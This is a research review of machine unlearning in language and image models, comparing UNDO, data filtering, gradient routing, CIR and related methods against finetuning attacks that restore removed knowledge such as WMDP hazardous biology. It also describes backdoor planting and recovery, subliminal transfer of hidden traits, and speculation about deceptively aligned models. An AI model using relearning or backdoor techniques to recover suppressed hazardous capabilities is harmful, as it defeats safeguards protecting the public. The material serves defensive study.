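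Distillation also needs compute to run the teacher. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, two to make the prediction and four to calculate the correction. A teacher of the same size adds two more for its own prediction, so distillation takes about a third more compute per token than ordinary training.

| At α = 0.6, relative to retraining on filtered data | Arithmetic | Language, if 35% is a share of steps | Language, if 35% is a share of the corpus |
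|---|---|---|---|
| Text processed | 20% | 21% | 70% |
| Computation including the teacher | 27% | 28% | 93% |

Lee and colleagues' main claim is that UNDO at its strongest setting is as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data, with 60 to 80 per cent of the compute. The same correction applies to these figures. When the two runs use equal batches, as in arithmetic, a step ratio of 0.6 means about 80 per cent of the compute, and a ratio of 0.8 means about 107 per cent, which is more than retraining uses.

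The ratio also leaves out the reference model's own training and any runs spent finding a suitable α. Leaving out the reference model's training is fair if a developer has already trained a model and then discovers a dangerous capability in it. For a developer who hasn't started training, filtering requires one training run, while UNDO requires one run plus most of another.

The other part of the claim is that UNDO needs labels for only 0.01 per cent of the pretraining data. In the language setting, the MaxEnt run took 100 steps with four sequences each, so it used about 400 Korean sequences. These contain at most 820,000 tokens, or 0.04 per cent of the corpus. The exact share depends on the length of the documents and how they are counted, but it is tiny in any case. The rest of the data in the distillation run can stay unlabelled.

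One critic in the online discussion found these results underwhelming. They had hoped for nearly full robustness from about 1 per cent of the pretraining compute, but even half of the possible robustness takes around 30 per cent. One of the researchers agreed that this is a lot of compute but said that developers previously had no option between ordinary unlearning and full retraining. Another researcher said that the percentages are better for comparing levels of damage than for predicting what a large company would pay.

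The researchers were surprised that full distillation took about as much computation as pretraining, since distillation often takes much less. They suggested two possible causes. They had not tuned the temperature, a setting that controls how much the training emphasises less likely tokens. They had also pretrained their models for only a short time, which makes the computation for any later training look large by comparison.

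Their best answer is that AI companies already distil large models into smaller ones, which are cheaper to run, so suppressing a capability beforehand would add very little to the cost. But the main experiments used students of the same size as their teachers, so they do not directly test this case. UNDO would also need a change, since a damaged copy of a large model cannot serve as a smaller student. The critic conceded one practical use for a light version of UNDO, which is that a company could use about 10 per cent of the compute to try it before committing to a full distillation run.

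### A test on hazardous knowledge

Lee and colleagues also tried UNDO on Gemma-2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter open-weight model from Google, with the biology and cybersecurity questions in WMDP. They suppressed the knowledge with MaxEnt or RMU, shrank the weights with α = 0.25 and no noise, and repaired the model on 300 million tokens. Web pages and Wikipedia made up 70 per cent of this text, and nearly all the rest was synthetic instruction data.

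Even the suppression step was harder than in the small models. The usual forget and retain texts for WMDP differ in many ways besides how hazardous they are, and Lee and colleagues suspected that the methods were teaching the model to tell the two collections apart without removing the knowledge that the WMDP questions test. They had Gemini Flash write questions and answers from both collections, so that the two sets had the same format and differed mainly in subject.

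UNDO made both suppressed models more resistant to relearning in both subjects, but it reduced their general ability. The table shows accuracy on MMLU's general exam questions after repair.

| Damage (α, with no noise) | MMLU accuracy after repair |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 55% |
| 0.25 | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 25% |

A score of 25 per cent is no better than guessing. The level of damage that worked well for Korean and multiplication therefore destroyed Gemma's measured general knowledge, and the repair did not restore it.

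At α = 0.25, UNDO had no clear lead over SAM, RepNoise and the other methods once Lee and colleagues took retained ability into account, although it was well ahead in the small models. On biology it lay on the Pareto frontier, meaning that no other tested method was better on both the wanted and the unwanted score, and on cybersecurity it was competitive. Some of the resistance to relearning may come from the damage itself, because a generally weaker model can also be slower to learn hazardous material.

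Lee and colleagues blame insufficient repair, which is plausible because the 300 million tokens used for repair were 0.015 per cent of the 2 trillion on which Google trained Gemma-2-2B. If α = 0.6 required 35 per cent of the corpus, as it did in the language setting, the repair would take 700 billion tokens, more than 2,000 times as many as were used. The runs took about seven hours on one H200, a high-end Nvidia chip. At the same speed, the full repair would take roughly 16,000 chip-hours, which a large company could easily afford. The test would therefore be feasible, but the WMDP experiment doesn't show whether UNDO would do as well on hazardous knowledge after a full repair as it did on Korean.

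WMDP is also a flawed measure of relearning because an attacked model could score well above the 25 per cent expected from guessing by picking up test-taking habits, without recovering any biology. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent on the biology questions. Lee and colleagues used the full set of questions, while O'Brien and colleagues used 868 questions that three other models had failed to answer from the options alone, and another version of the test that scores each answer without showing the alternatives.

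### Comparison with filtering by a classifier

The critic's deeper objection was that Unlearn-and-Distill may amount to filtering. On this view, an RMU model produces noise on text that looks harmful and otherwise predicts roughly what the original model would. It therefore contains an implicit classifier, and distilling it has about the same effect as filtering with that classifier. A developer could instead train an explicit classifier on a small set of labeled documents and use it during distillation. The student would copy the original model on harmless text and either skip flagged text or copy noise on it.

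The researchers' main reply was that the original model's predictions on harmless text can reveal what the filter was meant to hide. A suppressed teacher should reveal less, because suppression can also change its predictions on text that a classifier would let through. This depends on RMU changing the model's outputs on harmless text in ways that matter. The critic was about 60 per cent confident that it does not, and the researchers said they had not tested this.

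The results on children's stories only partly support the researchers. Filtering the distillation text failed because of this leak, but distilling from a suppressed teacher did not produce robustness either. Neither approach was as safe there as filtering the data before training the teacher.

The critic seems to be right about labels. The researchers stressed that unlearning needs labels for only a tiny fraction of the data, but a classifier also needs only a limited labeled sample and can then label the rest automatically. O'Brien and colleagues trained their classifier on 198,184 documents.

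A clearer advantage of suppression is that the developer can inspect the result early. A developer can test the suppressed model and adjust the method until the behaviour is satisfactory before starting the expensive distillation run. With filtered pretraining, the filter's effect is visible only after training, and a dangerous skill might still arise from a combination of documents that each look harmless. One of the researchers therefore described the method as more a response to a capability that has already appeared than a way to prevent one.

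### Leaving the data out from the start

Prevention has stronger evidence at larger scale. The 6.9-billion-parameter models in *Deep Ignorance* each trained on 550 billion tokens. Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B produced the filter's keyword list from 24,453 scientific documents on hazardous biology. The stricter version of the filter dropped every document with at least two of the keywords, about 8.4 per cent of the pretraining documents. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of ability on unrelated subjects.

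Their finetuning attack, which the models resisted, used about 37 times as many tokens as Lee and colleagues' attack in the language setting and took about 17 hours on two H200 chips. They also finetuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text. This did not change the filtered models' performance on hazardous biology, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-training defence that pushes a model's internal activations on harmful text away from their original directions.

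Filtering did not stop the models from using information supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Adding circuit breaking made them much worse at using it, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both finetuned the model and supplied the text. A robustly unlearned model would presumably have the same weakness, because it could still use a removed fact that appeared in the prompt.

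O'Brien and colleagues also tried to strengthen the filter by adding false information about hazardous biology to the training data. This gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone and often raised the models' scores on the hazardous questions. They suspect that even false text about biology made the models better at guessing the answers.

### Confining knowledge to removable weights

A filter's main practical weakness is the material it misses. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposed training on the unwanted text in a way that mainly changes a chosen part of the network, which the developer deletes after training. Training normally lets every example adjust every weight, but gradient routing blocks or rescales some of those adjustments depending on the example.

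They tested this on a 28-million-parameter model and a collection of children's stories, a fifth of which mentioned forests, trees or woodland. They added extra neurons to some layers, directed the learning from selected words in these forest stories into the new neurons, and then deleted those neurons. A very short finetuning run on the other stories repaired the side effects. As an attack, they retrained each model on 64 of the forest stories.

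When every forbidden story had a correct label, filtering was the most robust method. Gradient routing did no better than RMU after correcting for the general damage it caused. But when some forbidden stories had no label, gradient routing beat filtering before and after the attack, though it somewhat reduced performance on the other stories.

Cloud and colleagues attribute this to an effect they call absorption. Once the chosen neurons respond to trees, they also become active on unlabelled stories about trees and help predict them. The network then makes smaller errors on those stories, so training does less to build the same knowledge in other neurons. Filtering has no such effect, because the model learns as usual from any document the filter misses.

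They also trained a 0.7-billion-parameter model and routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "DNA". Deleting the chosen neurons at first raised the loss more on ordinary web text (1.94 nats) than on hazardous biology (1.69 nats). After a brief repair and some retraining on two hazardous documents, the loss was still 0.03 nats higher on web text and 0.18 higher on hazardous biology. The difference persisted when they excluded the 20 routed tokens, so the effect reached beyond those words. But retraining on two documents is a very weak attack, so this result is little evidence of how the method would fare against a determined adversary.

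Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, improved the method and tested it with much more finetuning. Their version, Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), reserves a few attention heads and neurons in every block of the network. It treats each training example according to its label:

| Label | What SGTM does |
|---|---|
| Unwanted | Updates only the reserved weights |
| Wanted | Switches the reserved weights off while the model makes its prediction, and updates the others |
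| Uncertain | Trains normally and can update all the weights |

The second rule teaches the model to manage without the reserved weights. After training, the developer sets them to zero.

Shilov and colleagues trained a 64-million-parameter model on stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish. They left 20 per cent of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deletion, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model whose training data included 965,000 tokens of Spanish. They call the ratio of these numbers leakage, which here is 0.965/144, or about 0.7 per cent. A filter that missed the same text would have a leakage of 100 per cent by definition. Their method's leakage fell as they increased model size from 8 million to 64 million parameters, which is encouraging but covers a very small range.

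In a more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. An automatic classifier assigned each article to one subject, so many articles outside biology still contained some biology. They compared SGTM with a weak filter, which removed only the biology articles, and a strict one, which also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. They then finetuned each model on an equal mixture of biology and other text until its loss on biology matched that of a model trained on everything.

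| Method | Finetuning steps needed | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

SGTM thus resisted relearning seven times as long as RMU and as long as the strict filter, while keeping more knowledge of neighbouring subjects than the strict filter did. It needed about 5 or 6 per cent more computation than ordinary training to reach the same general performance. Its lower performance with the same computation may explain a small part of its resistance. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with a weakly filtered model that they had stopped early to match its general loss, the two relearned at about the same rate in the later stages of the attack.

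The evidence for SGTM is limited to small models and to measurements of loss, because these models are too weak to give meaningful results on WMDP. Biology made up nearly 4 per cent of the training tokens, probably far more than hazardous material would in a normal corpus. Shilov and colleagues expect SGTM, like filtering, to be vulnerable when someone supplies the missing information in a prompt.

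A single SGTM run produces two usable models, one with the reserved weights and one without. A company could give the full version to trusted biologists and release the other. But the company has to choose which subject to isolate before training begins, whereas Unlearn-and-Distill and UNDO can start from a model that already exists.

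## Why models with the same outputs relearn at different speeds

Finetuning changes a model's weights, and how this affects its outputs depends on how the weights produce them. Two networks can therefore give the same output for every input, yet have their outputs change very differently after the same training step.

### A model with two weights

Suppose a network has one input x and two weights, a and b, and outputs abx. The unwanted skill is returning the input unchanged, which the network does when ab = 1. Networks with (a, b) = (0, 0.1) and (a, b) = (0, 3) both output zero for every input, so no test of their outputs can distinguish them.

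Now finetune both on the example x = 1 with target 1 and loss L = ½(ab − 1)². The gradients are

∂L/∂a = (ab − 1)b and ∂L/∂b = (ab − 1)a.

Since a is zero, the gradient on b is zero in both networks. The gradient on a is −0.1 where b = 0.1 and −3 where b = 3, thirty times as large. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step brings the outputs to 0.001 and 0.9. They differ by a factor of 900 because b also multiplies the new value of a. The network with b = 0.1 takes 42 steps to pass 0.9.

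A better learning rate narrows this gap but doesn't close it. At a rate of 1, the network with b = 0.1 passes 0.9 in five steps, while the one with b = 3 diverges. At a rate of 1/9, the network with b = 3 reaches the target in one step. This is a good reason to give the attacker the best rate for each model, as Lee and colleagues do.

The same model shows how copying an oracle can produce the fragile network. Suppose the reference model starts at (1/3, 3), where it has the skill, and is trained to match an oracle that always outputs zero. The gradients are at first 3 on a and 1/3 on b, so a changes nine times as fast. With small steps, the weights end near (0, 2.98). The outputs then match the oracle's and both gradients are zero, so further copying changes nothing. A fresh student starts with small weights, and copying does not push b to grow.

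In a real network, b would also support other skills. Suppose a second output, c × b × x, serves a wanted skill. Shrinking b would damage that output unless c grew to compensate. An oracle trained on the wanted skill alone might also have a fairly large b, which would help it learn the unwanted skill faster.

The general rule has the same form. For a small step on squared error, the outputs change by approximately

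−η J Jᵀ × (output − target),

where η is the learning rate and J is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. Two models with equal outputs have equal errors, but they can have different J. In the toy model with x = 1, J Jᵀ is a² + b².

### What finetuning leaves in place

In *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Bruce Lee gives a similar explanation for real networks. Lee argues that training compresses experience into weights that are useful for prediction, and that those weights support many behaviours at once rather than storing each capability in a separate module. Most unlearning methods change the weights little, so they break the connection between an input and the unwanted output but leave the underlying structure in place. Restoring that connection during relearning is easier than building the capability from nothing. In the toy model,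 a is the connection and b is the structure.

This would explain why the reference-started student relearned so quickly after matching the oracle. But Lee calls the explanation intuition-heavy and admits in a footnote to having no formal argument that it must hold.

Researchers have proved the narrower claim that matching outputs cannot guarantee that the structure is gone. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) consider a classifier whose last layer multiplies its internal activations h by a matrix W. If Wz = 0 for some nonzero vector z, then adding z to the activations of every forget example leaves the outputs unchanged, because W(h + z) = Wh. Anyone reading the activations could still detect the difference. In *Forgetting by Rewriting*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) show how to add every internal feature of the original model to any other model, connected to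 the output by zero weights, so that its outputs stay the same on every input. This construction is a larger version of the toy model with a = 0.

These proofs show that such networks exist but don't show that unlearning produces them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found a real case. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and planted a backdoor by giving 1 per cent of the training images a hidden trigger and a false label, so that the trigger would later control the model's answer. They then removed the directions in one layer's activations that best separated known poisoned images from clean ones. This reduced the backdoor's success rate from 77–100 per cent to 1.5–7.8 per cent across three kinds of trigger.

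When the edit was in the last layer, one training step on 120 clean and 8 poisoned images brought the backdoor's success rate back to between 76 and 100 per cent. A clean model stayed at 1 to 2 per cent. After an edit in a middle layer, recovery took five steps. This fits Lee's account, since an earlier edit leaves fewer intact layers before it. However, a backdoor is a much simpler behaviour than a language, and the experiments did not include language models.

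### The parallel with subliminal learning

Lee finds further support in subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025. A teacher model with some trait, such as a preference for a particular animal, generates data that seem unrelated to the trait, such as lists of numbers. A student model finetuned on those data can acquire the trait. According to Lee, this happens only when the teacher and student start from the same weights.

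A short calculation shows why the starting weights could matter. Let both models start at θ₀, and let the teacher's training move it a small distance δ to θ₀ + δ. Its outputs then change by about Jδ. If the student takes one step towards those outputs under squared error, its weights move by ηJᵀJδ. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's is

δ · ηJᵀJδ = η‖Jδ‖²,

which is never negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher, or at least not away from it, even when the inputs have nothing to do with the trait. A student that starts elsewhere has different derivatives, so the calculation no longer guarantees this.

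Lee thinks a fresh student copies only the behaviour its teacher displays. Lee speculates that distilling a deceptively aligned model, one that behaves well while hiding unsafe tendencies, into a fresh student might not transfer those tendencies.

Later evidence on the role of the starting weights is mixed. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer of three animal preferences between the OLMo and Qwen model families in either direction. For example, after training on numbers from an OLMo teacher that preferred tigers, Qwen chose tigers 2.6 per cent of the time, down from 8.4 per cent. But these families differ in much more than their starting weights. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that transfer in its experiments on base language models (those without later chat training) did not require the same starting weights, pretraining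 data, size or architecture.

The two findings may be compatible. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) proposes that the teacher and student must share the internal structures that link a trait to particular shifts in the outputs. If similar training does not create those structures by itself, the models have to start with similar weights. The transfer between separately initialised models suggests that training sometimes does create them.

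Starting from fresh weights therefore protects less against hidden traits than Lee's essay implies. This weakness does not undermine the oracle-matching result, because the oracle had no Korean to pass on. It matters more when a student copies a suppressed model, and in that case the relearning test is better evidence than the parallel.

### Forgotten classes in the internal representations

If Lee is right, some trace of a suppressed capability should remain inside the network. Yong and colleagues looked for one in image classifiers that had unlearned the airplane class from CIFAR-10. They froze each network's internal layers and trained a new linear output layer, called a linear probe, on all ten classes with their original labels. They also measured centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two networks arrange the same images internally. A score of 1 means the arrangements are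 identical apart from rotation and scale.

For comparison, they trained ten networks without airplane images, then finetuned them on five airplane images and counted the passes needed to reach 90 per cent accuracy on unseen airplanes.

| Model | Airplane accuracy before the attack | Probe accuracy on airplanes | CKA with retrained networks | Passes to relearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% | 98.2% | 0.580 | – |
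| Retrained without airplanes | 0% | 45.1% | 0.800 | 44–48 (7 of 10 models) |
| SSD | 0% | 70.2% | 0.603 | 25–35 (3 of 3 runs) |
| POUR-D | 0% | 70.2% | 0.630 | 15–16 (2 of 3 runs) |
| SCRUB | 0% | 46.0% | 0.517 | 4–5 (3 of 3 runs) |
| Amnesiac | 0% | 74.7% | 0.087 | Not reached (0 of 3 runs) |

The retrained networks' probe accuracy of 45 per cent is the right baseline, because features learned from other classes help to recognise airplanes. The class is much easier to recover from networks treated with SSD, which weakens weights that matter for the forget set, or POUR-D, which acts on internal representations. These networks also relearn the class sooner than the retrained ones, as Lee's account predicts.

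The other two methods fit this pattern less well. Amnesiac has the highest probe accuracy of the four unlearned models in the table, but it never recovered within the limits of the attack. SCRUB's probe accuracy is similar to a retrained network's, yet it recovered fastest. However, when it recovered, it misclassified every image from the other nine classes, so it may have been labelling everything an airplane. A probe can show that information is present, but it does not measure how quickly finetuning will connect that information to the outputs.

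### How far the weights move, and which ones

Lee's account also predicts that models that stay close to their original weights will relearn fastest. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues tested this with image classifiers in *From Dormant to Deleted* (2025). They made CIFAR-10 models unlearn 500 unusual airplane images that a model retrained without them would often get wrong. Several unlearning methods left accuracy on these images near 50 per cent, close to the retrained model's. Finetuning on the retain set alone then raised it to nearly 100 per cent, while the retrained model stayed near 50.

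They measured the straight-line distance between the original and unlearned weights,

‖θ_unlearned − θ_original‖,

which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The methods most vulnerable to relearning, including SCRUB and random relabelling, had moved the weights only a short distance. Methods that moved them further generally held up better.

They also gradually blended the original weights with the unlearned ones, testing the mixture at each point. Accuracy fell sharply when they blended the original and retrained models, even though both had started from the same random weights. This drop, called a barrier, did not appear when they blended the original and SCRUB models. The distance the weights moved was a more reliable predictor of resistance to relearning than the barrier was, because one method created a large barrier without moving the weights far and resisted relearning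 less well than methods that moved them further.

Siddiqui and colleagues then deliberately moved the weights away from those of the original model. One method added random noise to every weight and repaired the model on the retain set, much as UNDO damages and repairs language models. Another added a loss term that decreased as the weights moved farther from the original. Both resisted relearning much better than earlier methods, but the most resistant models also had the lowest test accuracy.

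Distance alone cannot fully explain relearning speed, as the toy model shows. Starting from (1/3, 3), a move to (0, 0.1) has length 2.92, and a move to (0, 6) has length 3.02. Both networks then output zero, but their first gradients on a are −0.1 and −6, so relearning is far easier after the slightly longer move.

Chen and colleagues therefore propose a measure of which weights changed, the Forget–Retain Alignment Gap (FRAG). It uses the two importance scores behind their pruning method, FRP: F is high for weights that matter more on forget text, and R is high for weights that matter more on retain text. If D lists the squared change in each weight, then

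FRAG = cos(F, D) − cos(R, D),

where cos is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists are proportional. Suppose three weights have F = (4, 1, 1) and R = (1, 4, 1). Changing only the first gives a FRAG of about 0.71, and changing only the second by the same amount gives −0.71. The distance is the same in both cases.

The reasoning behind FRAG resembles the toy model. The gradient on a weight is proportional to the activation that reaches it. If an activation is strong on forgotten text and nearly absent on retain text, finetuning on retain text barely moves the weights it feeds, so changes to those weights survive. Chen and colleagues note that this protection weakens when the attacker also has the forget set, so they tested the measure against an attack that used both retain and forget text.

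They ranked 30 unlearned Llama 3.2 models by FRAG and by how much extraction strength rose under attack. The rank correlation was −0.78 for FRAG, compared with −0.36 for distance. A value of −1 would mean that a higher score always went with less recovery. Because FRP is built on FRAG, they also tested whether the result depended on the FRP models. Without those models, the correlations were −0.74 for FRAG and −0.10 for distance.

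FRAG is better at separating broad types of method than at ranking similar ones. Pruning concentrates its changes in selected weights and scores far higher than methods such as NPO and RMU, which spread small changes across the network. Among the methods that spread their changes, Chen and colleagues' published averages show more recovery with higher FRAG, when there should be less. At both model sizes, RMU has the highest FRAG and recovered most, NPO has the lowest and recovered least, and GradDiff is between them on both measures. This is hard to reconcile with the strong overall correlation, though that correlation uses individual models rather than averages. It also covers only two sizes of Llama 3.2 on TOFU. In a smaller comparison on WMDP's cybersecurity questions with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, ranking RMU, Selective Pruning and FRP by FRAG matched their order by accuracy after the attack,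 while ranking by distance wrongly placed Selective Pruning ahead of FRP. These results are reasonable evidence that the location of a change matters, but FRAG ranks similar methods too poorly to replace a relearning attack yet.

### Whether cheap, robust removal is impossible

Lee draws a stronger conclusion from the failure of oracle matching, arguing that robust unlearning after training may be unachievable, at least with little effort. Lee suspects that no future method will work. Removing a capability would require rebuilding the structure that supports it, and the effort would grow with the amount of structure. Lee allows for an exception if frontier models become sparse and fully interpretable, and accepts that low-effort suppression may be enough for less serious threats.

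The experiment does not prove this, because oracle matching is ideal only in its targets. It specifies the right outputs but does not constrain the internal structure. Its failure shows that perfect output targets are not enough when training starts from the reference model. A method that reads or edits the weights can use information that oracle matching ignores. In the toy model, one edit, setting b to 0.1, would solve the problem. In a real network, the difficulty is finding the equivalent of b and changing it while preserving everything else that depends on it.

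The oracle's weights meet the standard, so such weights exist. The question is how much computation it takes to reach such weights from the reference model. An impossibility proof would have to specify a class of networks, a limit on computation and an attacker, then show that every method within the limit fails. Two experiments on small language models, with one way of copying the oracle, cannot establish that.

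Some models allow exact removal with little compute. Bhattacharjee and colleagues built image classifiers from fixed features and a linear output layer whose weights depend on the data only through stored sums. To delete an image, they subtract its contribution from the sums and solve for the weights again. Across 2,400 deletion requests, the result matched full retraining up to rounding error, and in one test solving again was 52 to 70 times faster than retraining.

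The method is limited by its features. With hand-designed filters, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only about 49 per cent. Features from a large pretrained network raised this to 98 per cent, but the method could not delete anything the pretrained network had itself learned. This supports Lee's diagnosis that learned structure is the obstacle, but also shows that any general impossibility claim has to be about that structure.

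### Unlearning that spares shared representations

Sondej and Yang (2025) challenge Lee's pessimism most directly, in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*. They argue that unlearning fails because it damages representations that harmful and harmless knowledge share. An attacker's finetuning data use the same representations, so finetuning repairs them. An unlearning update they computed for "The capital of France is Paris" affected "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84 per cent as strongly.

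CIR filters out the shared part before it changes any weights. In each layer, the weight update is the product of the incoming activations and the gradient at the layer's output. Sondej and Yang use principal component analysis to find the directions along which these two sets of vectors vary most across the forget text. They remove the average and the strongest few dozen components from each, then compute the update from what remains. They combine this with a loss that pushes the outputs of the feed-forward layers, where models seem to store much of their factual knowledge, away from their original directions.

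They tested CIR on Llama 3.1 8B with selected WMDP questions and stopped unlearning when loss on ordinary Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1 per cent. The attacker then finetuned the model on four fifths of the questions for 100 passes and tested it on the rest. Across 50 unlearning runs, the attack could undo only the forgetting that happened after retain-set loss had risen by more than 0.1 per cent. They found this threshold by trial and error, so it needs testing on other models and data.

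CIR reduced post-attack accuracy more than 30 times as much as the best competing method did. The other methods achieved almost no lasting reduction, so this multiple is less impressive than it sounds. However, CIR needed strikingly little computation, under three seconds per fact on a single chip.

Xiao and colleagues repeated this kind of test and added their own method, MCU, which targets the minor components of a model's representations. The table shows accuracy before and after the attack. "Years" contains questions about the dates of twentieth-century events. MLP Breaking is Sondej and Yang's loss without the filtering.

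| Method | WMDP cybersecurity | WMDP biology | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6% | 64.0% | 68.4% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 → 55.8% | 29.9 → 58.8% | 27.0 → 51.5% |
| MLP Breaking + MCU | 26.0 → 52.0% | 29.1 → 57.5% | 29.0 → 49.5% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2 → 37.2% | 22.1 → 29.7% | 32.7 → 39.4% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9 → 31.6% | 22.8 → 26.4% | 25.9 → 30.9% |

CIR makes the larger difference on all three datasets, and MCU helps most when added to CIR. The cybersecurity result falls short of Sondej and Yang's claim that unlearning without disruption stays robust. Loss on Wikipedia text again rose by only 0.1 per cent, yet the attack raised accuracy to 12 points above guessing.

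Xiao and colleagues explain the benefit of minor components with a simplified mathematical model in which the network responds linearly to small weight changes. If component k has variance σ_k² on the forget set, the share of its change that an attack reverses after T steps is approximately

1 − exp(−cσ_k²T),

where c is a constant. Suppose an attack reverses 90 per cent of the change in a dominant component. In the same number of steps, it reverses only about 2.3 per cent of the change in a component with a hundredth of the variance. The toy model follows the same law if b stays fixed and the steps are small, with b² in place of the variance. The formula assumes that the attacker's data share the dominant components of the forget set.

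An experiment by Xiao and colleagues supports this explanation. They removed equal numbers of dominant, middle-ranked or random components from the representations before computing the unlearning loss. On cybersecurity, accuracy after the attack was 31.6 per cent with the dominant components removed, 36.9 with the middle ones and 37.6 with random ones. The benefit therefore came from steering the unlearning away from the dominant components, not from removing components in general.

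Neither study compared its models with an oracle, so nobody knows how much of the remaining gap reflects retained knowledge. The 31.6 per cent accuracy in the cybersecurity test is above chance, but an oracle might also exceed chance after learning the style of the questions. Sondej and Yang found that the correct answer was the longest option in 52 per cent of the questions on which the attack improved accuracy, compared with 14 per cent of the others.

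The attacks also differ from Lee and colleagues' test, which trains directly on the unwanted domain and measures how quickly the skill returns. Sondej and Yang trained on some facts and tested others, as did Xiao and colleagues. Their results are good evidence that such finetuning no longer exposes many of the forgotten facts, but they do not show that the model would relearn those facts as slowly as an oracle if the attacker trained on them.

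Broad capabilities may be harder to unlearn with either method, because both rely on the assumption that the strongest shared components should be protected. This assumption makes sense for a single fact about a pathogen, because the features specific to that fact are rare. In a collection of Korean text, however, the most common representations are probably those of Korean itself, which the methods would then protect. Sondej and Yang acknowledge a similar problem with tendencies such as deception or power-seeking, which may depend on representations common throughout the training data.

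Researchers could test this on Lee and colleagues' small models by applying CIR and MCU to the reference model, with Korean or multiplication as the forget set, and then running the same attack on the unlearned model and the oracle. If the two learned at the same speed and the unlearned model kept its English or addition, that would refute Lee's claim in at least one case. If the unlearned model learned faster, that would count against these two methods but would not show that every low-compute method must fail.

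## Judging removal when no oracle is available

Training an oracle for a large deployed model costs too much, so an evaluator will usually have only the unlearned model and perhaps the original.

Such an evaluator can refute a claim of removal but cannot prove one. If the model produces a supposedly removed fact that nobody could have guessed, the information was still in its weights. If the model never produces it, the fact may be gone, or the evaluator may have used the wrong wording or finetuned at the wrong learning rate. A failure to recover the fact is therefore only as reliable as the tests used, and the best way to check those tests is to run them on models whose contents are already known.

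### Whether the oracle is a single target

People speak of "the oracle" as if it were one model. But large language models train in stages, perhaps on general text first, then on instructions, then on refusals of dangerous requests, and the order of the stages affects the final weights. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, asked what this means for unlearning. They call an unlearned model θ_u retrain-equivalent if its predictions on m test inputs are close enough to those of the retrained model θ_r:

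d(θ_u, θ_r) = (1/m) Σ ‖Pred(θ_u, x_i) − Pred(θ_r, x_i)‖² ≤ ε.

Their result concerns local unlearning, which uses only gradients computed on the forget set. Gradient ascent and NPO are local in their basic forms, but GradDiff, MaxEnt and RMU also train on the retain set, so they are not local.

The theorem covers linear regression with more weights than training examples. One model trains on dataset A and then on dataset B, while another trains on B and then on A. In each stage, a penalty keeps the weights near their values at the start of that stage, so the order leaves a trace in the final weights. Call the difference between the two models' weights Δ₀. Both models then unlearn the same forget set by gradient ascent. If X_U is the matrix of its k inputs and η is the learning rate, the difference after t steps is

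Δ_t = (I + (2η/k) X_Uᵀ X_U)^t Δ₀.

The formula for oracle matching in ridge regression has a minus sign in the same place. With a plus sign, each step stretches the difference between the two models in every direction that the forget inputs span. Yu and colleagues prove that after enough steps the distance between their predictions is at least

d ≥ (σ²‖PΔ₀‖² / 4m) · (1 + ρ)^(2t).

Here PΔ₀ is the part of the initial difference that lies in the span of the forget inputs, σ measures how strongly the test inputs respond to changes in that span, and ρ is an average rate of stretching. All three are positive, so the distance grows exponentially. If both models were within ε of the same retrained model, they would be within 4ε of each other. Once the bound passes 4ε, at least one of them is more than ε from the retrained model, so no fixed number of steps beyond that point can work for both histories.

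A small example shows both the effect and its main weakness. With a single forget input of length 1 and a learning rate of 0.05, each step of gradient ascent multiplies the gap between the models' predictions by 1.1. If the models start by predicting 2.0 and 2.1, the gap of 0.1 grows to 0.26 after ten steps and to 11.7 after fifty. But each model's error grows at the same rate. If the correct value is 1.9, the errors of 0.1 and 0.2 become 11.7 and 23.5 after fifty steps. By the time the bound is large, gradient ascent has ruined both models, and in practice developers stop well before that.

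The formula implies that the gap between two models on the forget inputs never shrinks, even in a short run. If the models start too far apart to both match the same target on those inputs, they stay too far apart.

One could also object that each model should have its own target, an oracle retrained in the same order without the forget set. The theorem does not rule out each model reaching its own oracle. The language-model experiments avoid this difficulty.

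### The same data in a different order

Yu and colleagues finetuned five base models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 1 to 14 billion weights, on four datasets: general instructions, TOFU's invented authors, school mathematics and refusals of unsafe requests. The refusals came first, second, third or last, while the other three datasets stayed in the same order. Without the refusals, all four training sequences would be identical, so the four versions of each model share one oracle. A method that matched this oracle would make all four versions behave alike.

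They then unlearned the refusals with gradient ascent, NPO and SimNPO. The table shows how far the average log-probability of a refusal fell in Llama 3.1 8B after one pass over the forget set. Larger numbers mean more forgetting.

| Position of the refusals in training | Gradient ascent | NPO | SimNPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 14.9 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| Second | 7.2 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| Third | 8.2 | 3.4 | 1.7 |
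| Last | 2.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method, models forgot least when they had learned the refusals last. Side effects also depended on the order. Gradient ascent's effect on math accuracy differed by 24 percentage points between versions of Llama 2 13B, and by 28 points between versions of Qwen2.5-14B.

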